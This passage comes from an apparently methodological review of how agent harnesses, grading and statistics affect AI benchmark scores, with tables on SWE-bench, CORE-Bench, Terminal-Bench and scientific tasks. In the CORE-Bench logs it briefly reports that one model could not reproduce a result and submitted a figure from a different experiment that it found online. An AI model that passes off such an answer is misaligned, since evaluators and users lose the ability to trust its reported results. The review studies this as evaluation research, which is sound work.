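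Leaderboards inflate the top score in the same way, because many developers submit agents and readers look at the top. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this inflation by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from a benchmark and ranking the agents again on each set. The two joint leaders among 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified scored 79.2%, of which an estimated 0.9 points was inflation. Seven of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Thirteen entries scored too close to the leaders to be separated from them. Across 14 benchmarks, the inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. It falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

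Readers of a leaderboard can count its entries but not the versions that developers tested and discarded. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how developers could privately test several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and publish only the best one, which raised their position.

The simplest remedy is to choose the version on one set of tasks and score it on another. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, do this repeatedly with different random splits and average the results, so that the outcome doesn't depend on a single split. With 70 tasks, a split leaves few for the final score. A team with too few tasks to split should at least report how many versions it tried and the score of each.

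Preregistration limits such choices by having researchers publish their plan before they collect the data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, provides a template that covers the exact model version, the full prompt, the budget, the number of retries, the rules for excluding results and the main outcome. It also asks researchers to disclose their pilot runs, including how many prompts they tried. To show why this matters, Vaccaro tested whether models shift their estimates towards a number they were just shown, using 2,430 combinations of reasonable design choices. The effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative, depending on the combination.

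Vaccaro wrote the template for behavioural experiments and considers ordinary benchmarks less vulnerable, because their test sets and metrics are fixed. Tests of research agents leave more choices to the evaluator. For example, an agent that finishes six runs out of ten and gets five right has a pass rate of 50% if unfinished runs count as failures, and 83% if the evaluator drops them. The choice of time limit, model judge, harness version and number of runs can also change the result. As with the tolerance, the evaluator should make these choices in advance and label any later analysis as exploratory.

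## What happens when only the harness changes

Changing the harness can nearly double an agent's score or leave it unchanged. Evaluators measure the effect by comparing one model's scores on the same tasks in two harnesses. Most of these experiments use software repair, where hundreds of tasks have automatic tests. Research agents also write and run code, so the same harness faults can affect them, though perhaps not to the same degree.

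### The parts of a harness

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness whose parts they could switch off one at a time. They ran four models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with a context window (the most text a model can take in at once) of 128,000 tokens:

| Harness | Nemotron 30B | Nemotron 120B | Nemotron 550B | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
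|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 25.2% | 44.0% | 65.8% | 68.6% |
| No context management | 24.8% | 40.2% | 59.8% | 67.4% |
| No stored plan | 13.6% | 46.6% | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| Shell commands only | 10.2% | 42.4% | 69.4% | 45.4% |

Context building matters most when the context window is small. The history of a long run can outgrow the window, which ends the run if the harness doesn't manage context. The complete harness deletes old tool output and, if that isn't enough, has the model summarize its earlier steps. With a window of 32,000 tokens, this raised Mistral's score from 12.6% to 63.8%. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found the same pattern with a package that shortened old tool output and warned the model when it was stuck. With a window of about 20,000 tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 72 of 169 tasks with the package and 43 without it. With a window of 262,000 tokens, it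 solved 101 with the package and 102 without it. Shortening can do harm if it removes something the model needs later, such as the long delays in the muon data.

Tools determine which actions a model can take. In the shell-only version, the model has to type commands to read, search and edit files. The smallest model kept requesting the missing tools, which ended 66% of its shell-only runs on a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench. The largest model combined several steps into one command and solved slightly more tasks at about half the cost. Mistral's score fell 23 points on software repair but rose seven on Terminal-Bench, where it already did most of its work through the shell. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so that gain could be due to chance.

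How a harness handles errors determines whether a small fault ends the run. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code and two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. When a response from Qwen3.8-27B reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did not, and 34 of its runs on 445 tasks ended with a cut-off response. All but one of those runs failed. OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two harnesses with this model. With a higher length limit, OpenCode's successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 runs. This suggests that the cut-offs caused part of the deficit, but the increase was not statistically significant.

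A harness can also give the model a memory outside the conversation. Fan and colleagues stored the model's plan and added it to every call. This nearly doubled the smallest model's score, mainly because the model kept working long enough to edit a file. The two strongest models scored up to two points lower with the plan, but their costs fell by about 30%. Another form of memory let models retrieve deleted tool output, but they rarely used it, and it did not improve their average score.

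The evidence on self-checking is weaker, because few experiments vary it alone. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that agents had about twice the odds of solving a task when they ran tests after their last edit, with the harness, programming language and run length held constant. Part of this association may arise because agents that are close to a solution have more reason to test it. A check can also repeat the mistake it is meant to catch. For example, an agent that leaves the background out of its muon fit might test the program on simulated data that also lacks background.

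Stopping rules save money on hopeless runs but can also end productive ones. Fan and colleagues' harness sends a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures. In simulation work, such a rule could stop an agent that was only checking whether a slow job had written its output file.

### CORE-Bench

The best-known case from scientific work involves CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results. In its hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets the code and data behind a paper in computer science, medicine or the social sciences. It has to install the software, run the analysis and answer questions about the output. This version originally had 45 tasks.

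CORE-Bench is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which a team at Princeton University set up to compare models independently. The *HAL* page lists 26,597 runs on nine benchmarks. The team built a standard harness for each benchmark so that it could swap models in and out, assuming that models and harnesses were only loosely coupled. For CORE-Bench, this was CORE-Agent.

In late November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, below the older Opus 4.1. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, where it scored 78%. The HAL team spent three days checking the result and published its account in December as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The team compared four models in both harnesses:

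| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −4 |

According to Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, each of these scores comes from a single run. An unpaired 95% interval on each difference is about ±20 percentage points, or nine tasks. The gain for Opus 4.5 is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the reversal for Opus 4.1 could be.

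The rise from 42% to 78% came from the harness, since the same grader scored both runs. The further rise to 95% came from regrading the same answers. The team accepted eight answers affected by grading problems and removed one task whose data had disappeared from the web, which left two failures in 44 tasks.

Some of the grading errors came from the tolerance. The team had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval. For three runs with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the usual interval is

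x̄ ± 4.30 · s · √(1 + 1/3) ≈ x̄ ± 5.0s

If a program gives exactly the same output every time, s and the width of the interval are both zero, so the grader rejects a correct answer that differs only in its last decimal places. Other tasks had ambiguous wording, and the grader accepted only one reading. These faults had been hard to notice when the best agents scored about 20%, because few runs got far enough to reach them. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code often solved tasks with correct methods that the team had not expected.

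Comparing 42% with 95% would mix the effect of the harness with that of regrading, since the team did not report a regraded score for CORE-Agent. Later results on a repaired benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, give a fairer comparison. Nadgir and colleagues corrected 15 task errors, dealt with 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts and added ten new tasks, leaving 39 in total. On this version, they report that Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in CORE-Agent and 89.7% in Claude Code, a gap of three tasks, down from 16. Claude Code therefore does not nearly double the score on the repaired benchmark, but it's unclear how much of the original gap came from grading because the two comparisons used different tasks.

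The HAL team was unsure why Opus 4.5 did so much better in Claude Code and suggested two explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but held back stronger ones.

The result undermined HAL's assumption of loose coupling, and the team began to consider choosing harnesses to suit particular models. The team has since paused adding new models to the leaderboard to work on measuring reliability. How well harnesses agree on the ranking of models also varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated this agreement at 0.15 to 0.85 across HAL's benchmarks, where 1 is perfect agreement.

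### METR's comparison

In February 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found no such advantage for vendor harnesses. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. Readers had wondered whether METR's simple harnesses understated models' abilities.

METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a basic loop in which the model acts, gets the result and acts again. It also ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe. Before each action, Triframe calls the model once for advice, several times to propose actions, and several more times to rate the proposals.

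METR estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results at random and recalculates both time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, as you would expect if the two harnesses were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests Triframe is better, but the difference isn't statistically significant because the figure would have to be below about 2.5%. These percentages don't measure the size of the difference. METR concluded that the harness didn't make a huge difference for these two models, but a moderate one is still possible.

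METR also looked for reasons the vendor harnesses might have scored too low. Its scorer had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so METR regraded them. It also raised Claude Code's budget from 8 to 32 million tokens, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR still thought better prompts, such as ones telling the agent not to give up early, could produce a moderate gain.

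One possible explanation is that vendors design these harnesses for use with a person who checks in during the work, and METR's runs had no one doing this. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted. In one task that allowed only a few queries to a function, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code several times used up most of them in an automated script that didn't print the answers. An agent that did this with a real instrument would waste scarce measurement time.

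Opus 4.5 therefore did far better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, but only about as well as in ReAct, which is a bare loop. The two comparisons used different tasks, but if Claude Code had a large general advantage with this model, it should have beaten ReAct too. The 36-point gap is thus more likely due to a weakness in CORE-Agent, or to how CORE-Bench graded its answers, than to any special strength of Claude Code.

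### The private-suite study

METR compared harnesses on a single overall measure, which can hide opposite effects on different kinds of task. Arjmandi (2026) found signs of such opposite effects in *Harness or Model?*, which compares vendor harnesses with deepagents, a third-party harness that works with models from several companies. Arjmandi ran Opus 4.8 in both Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and deepagents, and GPT-5.5 in both Codex and deepagents.

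The tasks came from a private collection, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. Some were changes to four private code repositories, and others were programming-contest problems published after the models' training. Each agent attempted 80 tasks twice. Arjmandi deliberately included all 24 tasks on which the two vendor agents had disagreed in a first pass, so the averages do not represent the whole collection.

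| Model and tasks | Vendor harness | Deepagents | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 (−10.0 to +7.5) |
| Opus 4.8, 61 repository tasks | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 (−17.2 to −0.8) |
| Opus 4.8, 19 contest tasks | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 (+2.6 to +44.7) |
| GPT-5.5, all 80 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 (−4.4 to +6.9) |
| GPT-5.5, 61 repository tasks | 41.8% | 40.2% | +1.6 (−5.7 to +9.0) |
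| GPT-5.5, 19 contest tasks | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Neither model had a clear average advantage in either harness, though the intervals allow for differences of several points. For Opus 4.8, the average combines two opposite effects:

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.2 points

A different mix of tasks would have produced a different winner. When Arjmandi shuffled the "repository" and "contest" labels at random, a contrast this large appeared only about 0.3% of the time. But Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results and could have divided the tasks in other ways. Confirming the pattern would require a new experiment with the split fixed in advance.

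The comparison also depends on how the evaluator treats unfinished runs. Each run had a 20-minute limit, after which the grader scored whatever code the agent had written. With Opus 4.8, deepagents hit the limit in 32 of its 160 runs, and 11 of those had already produced a correct solution. The vendor harness hit the limit once. If every timeout counted as a failure, as an early plan for the study specified, the deepagents score would fall from 50% to about 43% and the vendor harness would lead by almost six points.

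### Vendor tuning, ageing harnesses and the kind of task

Vendor tuning probably does help some models. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety compared Codex with a plain command-line harness on 731 software tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in Codex and 50.5% in the plain harness, a gap that could be due to chance. The small GPT-5.4 nano scored 52.1% in Codex and 37.4% in the plain harness. A smaller model may depend more on the tools it knows from training, as the smallest Nemotron did.

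Claude Code gives recent Claude models a small advantage at best. Liu and Han report that Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest SWE-bench tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 other tasks, Claude Code led by about two points. On tasks modelled on a research intern's work, Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 scored 62.2% in Claude Code and 68.3% in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell.

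The size of any advantage from a vendor's own harness also depends on which harness it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues cite SWE-bench Pro scores for Opus 4.5 of 55.4% in Claude Code and 45.9% in one standardized harness, a gap of 9.5 points. The same model scored 51.4% in the plain harness that CAIS used, 4 points below the Claude Code score.

Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks of CORE-Bench v1.1 in CORE-Agent, compared with 36 in Claude Code. This counts against the ageing explanation, which fits Opus 4.5's low original score but predicts that still newer models would also struggle in CORE-Agent. Age alone also made little difference to Claude Code. Liu and Han ran Opus 5 in the current version and in a release from a year earlier, and the two scores were within one task of each other on the 45 hardest tasks.

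GPT-5.4 solved about half the tasks in CORE-Agent and nearly all of them in Codex. The logs of Nadgir and colleagues show how a fault in a harness may make one model fail a task that another solves. In one task, both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 found that CORE-Agent's links to the data pointed to the wrong folder. Opus 4.6 repaired the links and reproduced the result. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published figure and submitted one from a different experiment. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 also read answers off images in 56% of cases, compared with 1% in Codex. When agents fell back on images after abandoning the original code, only about half their answers were right.

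An advantage on one set of tasks may not carry over to another, even within software repair. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks and by less than two on the other 445. An apparent advantage can also be noise. Liu and Han found that swapping harnesses changed the outcome on 13% of the hardest tasks, the same share as rerunning an unchanged agent, while swapping models changed it on 26%.

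Liu and Han also ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 150 data-analysis tasks, which are closer to scientific work. Claude Code had the highest score of the three harnesses in the first run and the lowest in the second.

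## Dividing a score between model and harness

Running one model in two harnesses shows how much the harness changes that model's score. To learn whether the harness matters more than the model, or whether a harness suits some models better than others, evaluators need a crossed comparison, in which several models each run in several harnesses on the same tasks.

The smallest crossed comparison has two models and two harnesses. Bjarnason and colleagues provide one, with ten runs of 500 software-repair tasks behind each score:

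| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE | 31.4% | 34.4% |

Nano-agent is a minimal harness that the researchers wrote, and R2E-Gym is the harness DeepSWE was trained in. Switching from nano-agent to R2E-Gym lowers Devstral-2's score by 28.6 points and raises DeepSWE's by 3.0. Devstral-2 scores 32 points higher than DeepSWE in nano-agent and about the same in R2E-Gym. Statisticians call this dependence on the harness an interaction. Its size is the difference between the two changes, 31.6 points, which is far too large to be noise between runs.

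### The three-way split

In a full grid, let y_mh be the score of model m in harness h, and let μ be the average of all the scores. Each score then divides into four parts:

y_mh = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh

The model effect α_m is the model's average score across harnesses minus μ. The harness effect β_h is the harness's average score across models minus μ. The interaction γ_mh is what remains of the score after subtracting μ, α_m and β_h, so it is positive when a model scores higher in a harness than the sum of those three terms.

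To compare the parts, square each effect and average it over the grid. This gives three variances, V_M for the model, V_H for the harness and V_MH for the interaction, and they add up exactly to the variance of all the scores:

V_total = V_M + V_H + V_MH

Squaring the sum also produces products such as α_m·β_h, but these cancel because each kind of effect adds up to zero across the grid. If the evaluator repeats the runs, the variation between repeats adds a fourth term.

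Zhang and colleagues published a grid small enough to work by hand. They ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice in each of three versions of a harness. The minimal version keeps adding every step to the context and never retries a failed tool. The improved version compresses old steps, shortens the tool descriptions and retries some failures. The full version also checks the work at each step and can return to an earlier state when the agent goes round in circles. The scores are percentages:

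| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

1. The model effects are +0.06, +0.89 and −0.94. The average of their squares is V_M = 0.56 squared points.
2. The harness effects are −4.94, −0.11 and +5.06, so V_H = 16.67.
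3. For GLM-5.1 in the full harness, the averages predict 58.1 + 0.1 + 5.1, or about 63.2. It scored 65.5, so the interaction is +2.3. Doing this for all nine scores gives V_MH = 1.81.

The total is 19.04, of which the harness accounts for 88%, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%.

Zhang and colleagues summarize the grid differently. The variance of a model's scores across harnesses averages 18.48, and the variance across models within a harness averages 2.37, so they report a ratio of 7.8. But a model's score changes between harnesses because of both the harness effect and the interaction, so 18.48 is V_H + V_MH. Similarly, 2.37 is V_M + V_MH. *MedicalHarness* proves that this holds for any complete grid. About three quarters of the 2.37 that Zhang and colleagues call model variance is therefore interaction.

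### How far the ratio can be trusted

Zhang and colleagues use the grid to support their Binding Constraint Thesis, which holds that, on long tasks and among models of comparable ability, the harness often affects scores at least as much as the model does. They also argue that because the model has no memory of its own, recovering from an error depends on the harness feeding the right information back. On SWE-bench Pro, they note, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness. They cite a gap about twice as large between Claude Opus 4.5's scores in two different harnesses. They don't claim that the ratio of 7.8 is universal.

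The ratio of harness variance to model variance depends heavily on how comparable the models are. Zhang and colleagues chose these three because their scores on a public coding leaderboard were 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6, so the model variance was likely to be small. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower in every harness, the harness variance would still be 18.48, but the model variance would be 104, and the ratio would fall from 7.8 to 0.18.

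The choice of harnesses also raised the ratio. The minimal harness was deliberately bare, and few people would choose one that never retries a failed tool call. Without the minimal harness, the ratio is 3.3.

Then there is noise. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeats of the 500-task benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The median corresponds to a variance of 2.25 squared points. With 100 tasks instead of 500 the variance is five times as large, and averaging two runs halves it, so the expected noise in each score of the grid is

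2.25 × 5/2 ≈ 5.6 squared points

Chance alone would then give three equally good models an average variance of two thirds of this, or about 3.7. The observed model variance is only 2.37. By this estimate, the grid provides no evidence that the three models differ, and the ratio's denominator is little more than noise. Noise also adds about 3.7 to the harness variance, but subtracting it leaves nearly 15, so the harness effect is real.

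This estimate assumes that the agents in the grid are about as erratic as those of Bjarnason and colleagues, but they seem less erratic. The two runs behind each score never differ by more than one point, although that much noise would usually produce gaps of several points. Either these agents are unusually consistent or the two runs were not fully independent. Even with perfectly consistent agents, a different choice of tasks could change the order of the models. If two models get different results on 16 of the 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about four points, and the largest gap between models in any of the three harnesses is five points.

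Zhang and colleagues also count ranking reversals, where one model beats another in one harness but loses to it in a second. They found six in nine comparisons, and each model came first in one harness. Six is the maximum, because with three harnesses, any two models must finish in the same order in at least two of them. But if the three models were equally good and chance alone set the order in each harness, all six reversals would occur 47% of the time.

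By contrast, the model mattered more than the harness in a larger grid. *MedicalHarness* covers five open-weight models in five harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, with three runs of 107 medical tasks. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and differences between runs for 18%. The ratio that Zhang and colleagues use was 0.18 on clinical calculations and 0.64 on finding facts in long patient histories. Leaving out two of the five models raises the second figure to 1.45, which makes the harness look more important than the model.

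The logs also show that, on the calculation and fact-finding tasks, harnesses affected scores mostly by changing how often the agent gave an answer at all. The share of runs with an answer varied by up to 54 points between harnesses. On questions that the agent answered in every harness, scores usually varied by only two to six points.

### Item response theory

Public leaderboards include far more models and harnesses than a research group could afford to test in every combination, but most combinations have no results. Simple averages can then mislead, since a poor harness will look good if only strong models run in it. Bulut handles the missing results with item response theory, a family of statistical methods developed for exams.

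A student's mark depends on the student and on the questions. Item response theory separates the two by giving each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test-takers' right and wrong answers. A common extension multiplies θ − b by a third number, the discrimination, which is large for questions that separate strong and weak test-takers sharply.

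The units are log-odds, so θ − b = ln(P/(1 − P)). On this scale, improving from 89% to 99% takes about six times as large a gain in ability as improving from 50% to 60%, because an agent at 89% has to eliminate nearly all its remaining failures.

Bulut treats agents as the test-takers and benchmark tasks as the questions, then splits each agent's ability:

θ = α_m + β_h + γ_mh

The three terms again stand for the model, the harness and their pairing. Suppose a model has an effect of 1.0, its harness 0.5 and the pairing −0.2. The agent's ability is 1.3, so it solves a task of difficulty 1.3 half the time. In a harness with an effect of −0.5 and the same pairing effect, it would solve the task 27% of the time. The method assumes that each kind of effect follows a bell curve and estimates how wide each curve is. The shares of variance come from those widths:

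| Data | Runs | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed part | 35 | 81% (54–93%) | 14% (2–39%) | 5% (2–14%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all | 143 | 88% (82–93%) | 8% (4–14%) | 4% (2–6%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. Each "run" here is one submission to a leaderboard, covering the whole benchmark.

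The first row is the least reliable, although it uses the most SWE-bench data. Of its 111 models, 93 appear in only one harness, and 39 of its 65 harnesses were used with only one model. If a company submits its own model in its own harness and neither appears anywhere else, the results show only the combined effect of the model and harness, and the split between them depends on the assumed bell curves.

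For the second row, Bulut removed every run whose model appeared in only one harness or whose harness contained only one model, and repeated this until no such runs remained. That left ten models and ten harnesses. The intervals are wide, and a statistical test could not rule out a harness effect of zero. Models and harnesses overlap much more in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where 29 of the 55 models appear in more than one harness, usually with five attempts at each task. All three effects were statistically significant there.

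The pairing effects are small on average, but they can matter for a particular agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in a harness from the software company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in it, compared with 38% to 39% in two other harnesses. Reversals were much rarer in the crossed SWE-bench data than in the three-by-three grid, as expected when the models differ more in ability. Two models changed places in two of 15 comparisons, both times with small gaps.

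Knowing the harness did little to improve predictions of new scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Bulut predicted a new agent's score from other runs of its model and its harness, with an average error of 4.1 points. Averaging the model's other scores gave an error of 4.9 points. On SWE-bench Verified, this simple average did slightly better, with an error of 7.2 points compared with 7.4 for the prediction that also used the harness.

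Harnesses can account for a small share of the variance in scores and still make a useful difference. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the standard deviation was 1.55 log-odds units for models and 0.47 for harnesses. If an agent solves a task half the time, switching to a harness one standard deviation better raises its chance of success to 62%, while switching to a model one standard deviation better raises it to 82%. The standard deviation for models is about three times that for harnesses, but the variance is about 11 times as large because it is the square of the standard deviation.

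These are also correlations, because developers choose which models and harnesses to combine and tend to submit combinations that work. The pairing term also includes differences between versions of a harness and noise between runs. Faulty records can distort it too. Bulut found two runs whose task results contradicted their reported scores, including one with a reported score of 69.6% whose file marked every task as failed. Keeping those two runs would have made the pairing variance more than five times as large.

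### Eight scientific domains

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran a crossed comparison on scientific tasks, with more than 25,000 runs in eight domains. In some domains, the agent follows a known procedure, such as simulating a material or operating an atomic force microscope. In others, it has to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify unknown ions by adding chemicals to a simulated solution.

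One study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two harnesses. In the ReAct harness, the model writes its reasoning and its next action as ordinary text. In the tool-calling harness, it sends a structured request through the developer's interface. The harnesses were otherwise almost the same.

Each model first answered separate sets of questions about the knowledge and the reasoning that each domain requires, and its abilities were estimated from the answers using item response theory. A statistical model then predicted success on the research tasks from these abilities, the domain and difficulty level, the harness and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and difficulty level for 30.1%, the harness for 1.5% and the length of the tool descriptions for 0.1%.

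Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the model determines performance and the harness hardly matters. For their models and harnesses, the first half is right. But the 1.5% leaves out the interaction, because none of the eight statistical models they considered has a term for the pairing of model and harness. Their published scores show that it was large. Averaged equally over the 17 combinations of domain and difficulty level, the scores are:

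| Model | ReAct | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.8% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | 20.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.6% | 31.6% |

Splitting this grid the same way as the software grid gives 77% for the model, 5% for the harness and 18% for the interaction. Nearly all the interaction comes from GPT-OSS-120B, which is far behind GPT-4o in ReAct and well ahead of it with tool calling. On the task of modelling a molecule on a catalyst's surface, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0% in ReAct and 100% with tool calling. It probably had trouble with ReAct's text format, since its perfect score with tool calling shows that it has the scientific ability for the task. Testing it only in ReAct would have led an evaluator to underestimate it.

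The study also examined how the agents reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in a sample of logs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and linked the steps that depended on one another. In 68% of the logs, the agent collected evidence and never used it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without testing it, and it revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 requested a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, then guessed without using the list.

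Ríos-García and colleagues say these habits persist across harnesses, but the 68% comes only from ReAct logs. Their evidence from both harnesses is a separate set of 773 runs, which experts labelled by hand for behaviours such as checking a result or repeating a failed step. Most behaviours differed more between models than between harnesses. Exceptions included Claude Sonnet 4.5's explicit planning statements, which numbered 240 in ReAct and 34 with tool calling.

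The 68% is also hard to interpret as a measure of poor reasoning. A log counts toward it if the agent leaves even one piece of evidence unused, so an agent that gathers more evidence has more chances to fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most successful model, ignored evidence in 81% of its logs, and GPT-OSS-120B, which achieved almost nothing in ReAct, did so in 35%. A human chemist may also order a measurement and not use it. The figure shows that the agents were often careless with evidence, but without a rate for people on the same tasks, it doesn't show that they were worse than scientists.

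Ríos-García and colleagues also argue that a better harness can't repair this reasoning. To test this, they started agents partway through a task, with steps copied from an earlier successful run. One or two copied steps improved the success rate when the task was to train a model that predicts a material's properties. When agents had to identify molecules or ions, they improved only if they received almost the whole solution. This is good evidence that a brief head start doesn't help with the harder tasks, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of help, such as a harness that lists unused evidence before it accepts a final answer.

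### Why the shares differ

The studies look contradictory if each share is taken as a fact about AI agents in general. They are compatible once you look at what each one compared:

| Comparison | Models | Harnesses | Model share | Harness share | Pairing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, three-by-three grid | 3, chosen for similar scores | 3 versions, one bare | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Software, crossed SWE-bench runs | 10 | 10 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
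| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 55 | 45 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Eight scientific domains | 3, of very different ability | 2, nearly alike | 77% | 5% | 18% |

A factor gets a large share when its examples differ widely. Zhang and colleagues compared similar models in very different harnesses, and Ríos-García and colleagues did the reverse. The full set of SWE-bench runs that Bulut analysed was submitted over nearly three years, so part of the model's large share reflects AI progress over that time. Bulut's shares are also in log-odds, while the two small grids are in percentage points. The total behind the 41.4% that Ríos-García and colleagues report includes differences between scientific domains, which Bulut's method counts as task difficulty and leaves out.

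The first row may be the closest guide for a physicist choosing between two of the latest models, because those models are likely to have similar scores. The rows where the model's share is large are more relevant to a physicist deciding whether to replace a two-year-old model. Only the last row uses scientific tasks, and its models are old by late 2026. Its two harnesses are also basic loops, so it is weak evidence of how much a scientist would gain from a full-featured harness such as Codex or Claude Code.

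An evaluator who runs a crossed comparison should therefore choose the models and harnesses that readers are deciding between, and publish every score in the grid as well as the shares. Zhang and colleagues also ask for a "harness card" listing each harness's tools, context rules, retries, checks, permissions, limits and logs, so that readers can see how the harnesses differ.

Measuring the interaction takes more data than measuring the average effects. For two models in two harnesses, the interaction is a difference between differences, so its standard error is twice that of a single score. If each score has the expected variance of 5.6 squared points, the standard error is 4.7 points, and an interaction smaller than about nine points could easily be chance. Running the whole three-by-three grid on 100 tasks cost $216. Running it on all 500 would cost only about $1,100 and would cut the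 standard error to 2.1 points.

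## Testing a custom harness against an off-the-shelf agent

A research group that builds its own harness usually wants to know whether the harness does better research than Claude Code or Codex. Running both on the same tasks isn't enough to tell, because a custom harness tends to differ from an off-the-shelf one in its budget, tools and instructions as well as its software, and any of these could produce the gain.

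### The comparison protocol

A fair test changes the harness and keeps everything else the same.

1. Use the same current model in both harnesses, with the same reasoning setting (how long the model thinks before it acts).
2. Compare against a strong general harness in a recent version. A single prompt is too easy to beat.
3. Give both agents the same data, software and web access.
4. Set the same budget, and report what each agent actually used.
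5. Spend the same effort on tuning. If the team revised its harness for a month, the off-the-shelf agent should get more than one untested prompt.
6. Tune both on development tasks and score them on separate tasks, preferably from different papers.
7. Remove the custom harness's components one at a time and rerun the test.

*SciNav* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) presents a custom harness that meets some of these conditions. The harness writes five candidate programs for each scientific task, has the model compare them in pairs, and keeps improving the best ones. On ScienceAgentBench with GPT-4o, it solved 18.6% of the tasks, compared with 15.0% for Self-Debug, which writes one program and repairs it using the error messages. The difference is fewer than four tasks out of 102, which the paper reports as a 24% relative gain. SciNav cost $0.34 per task and Self-Debug $0.03, so Self-Debug could have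 made 11 attempts for the same money.

When Zhang and Sun replaced SciNav's pairwise comparisons with random choice, success fell to 15.2%, about the same as Self-Debug. This suggests that extra attempts achieved little without a good way of choosing among them, though with so few tasks the drop could also be chance. In a comparison using an older version of GPT-4o, SciNav succeeded on 16.1% of tasks at half the cost of OpenHands, a general-purpose harness that succeeded on 13.1%, a difference of only three tasks.

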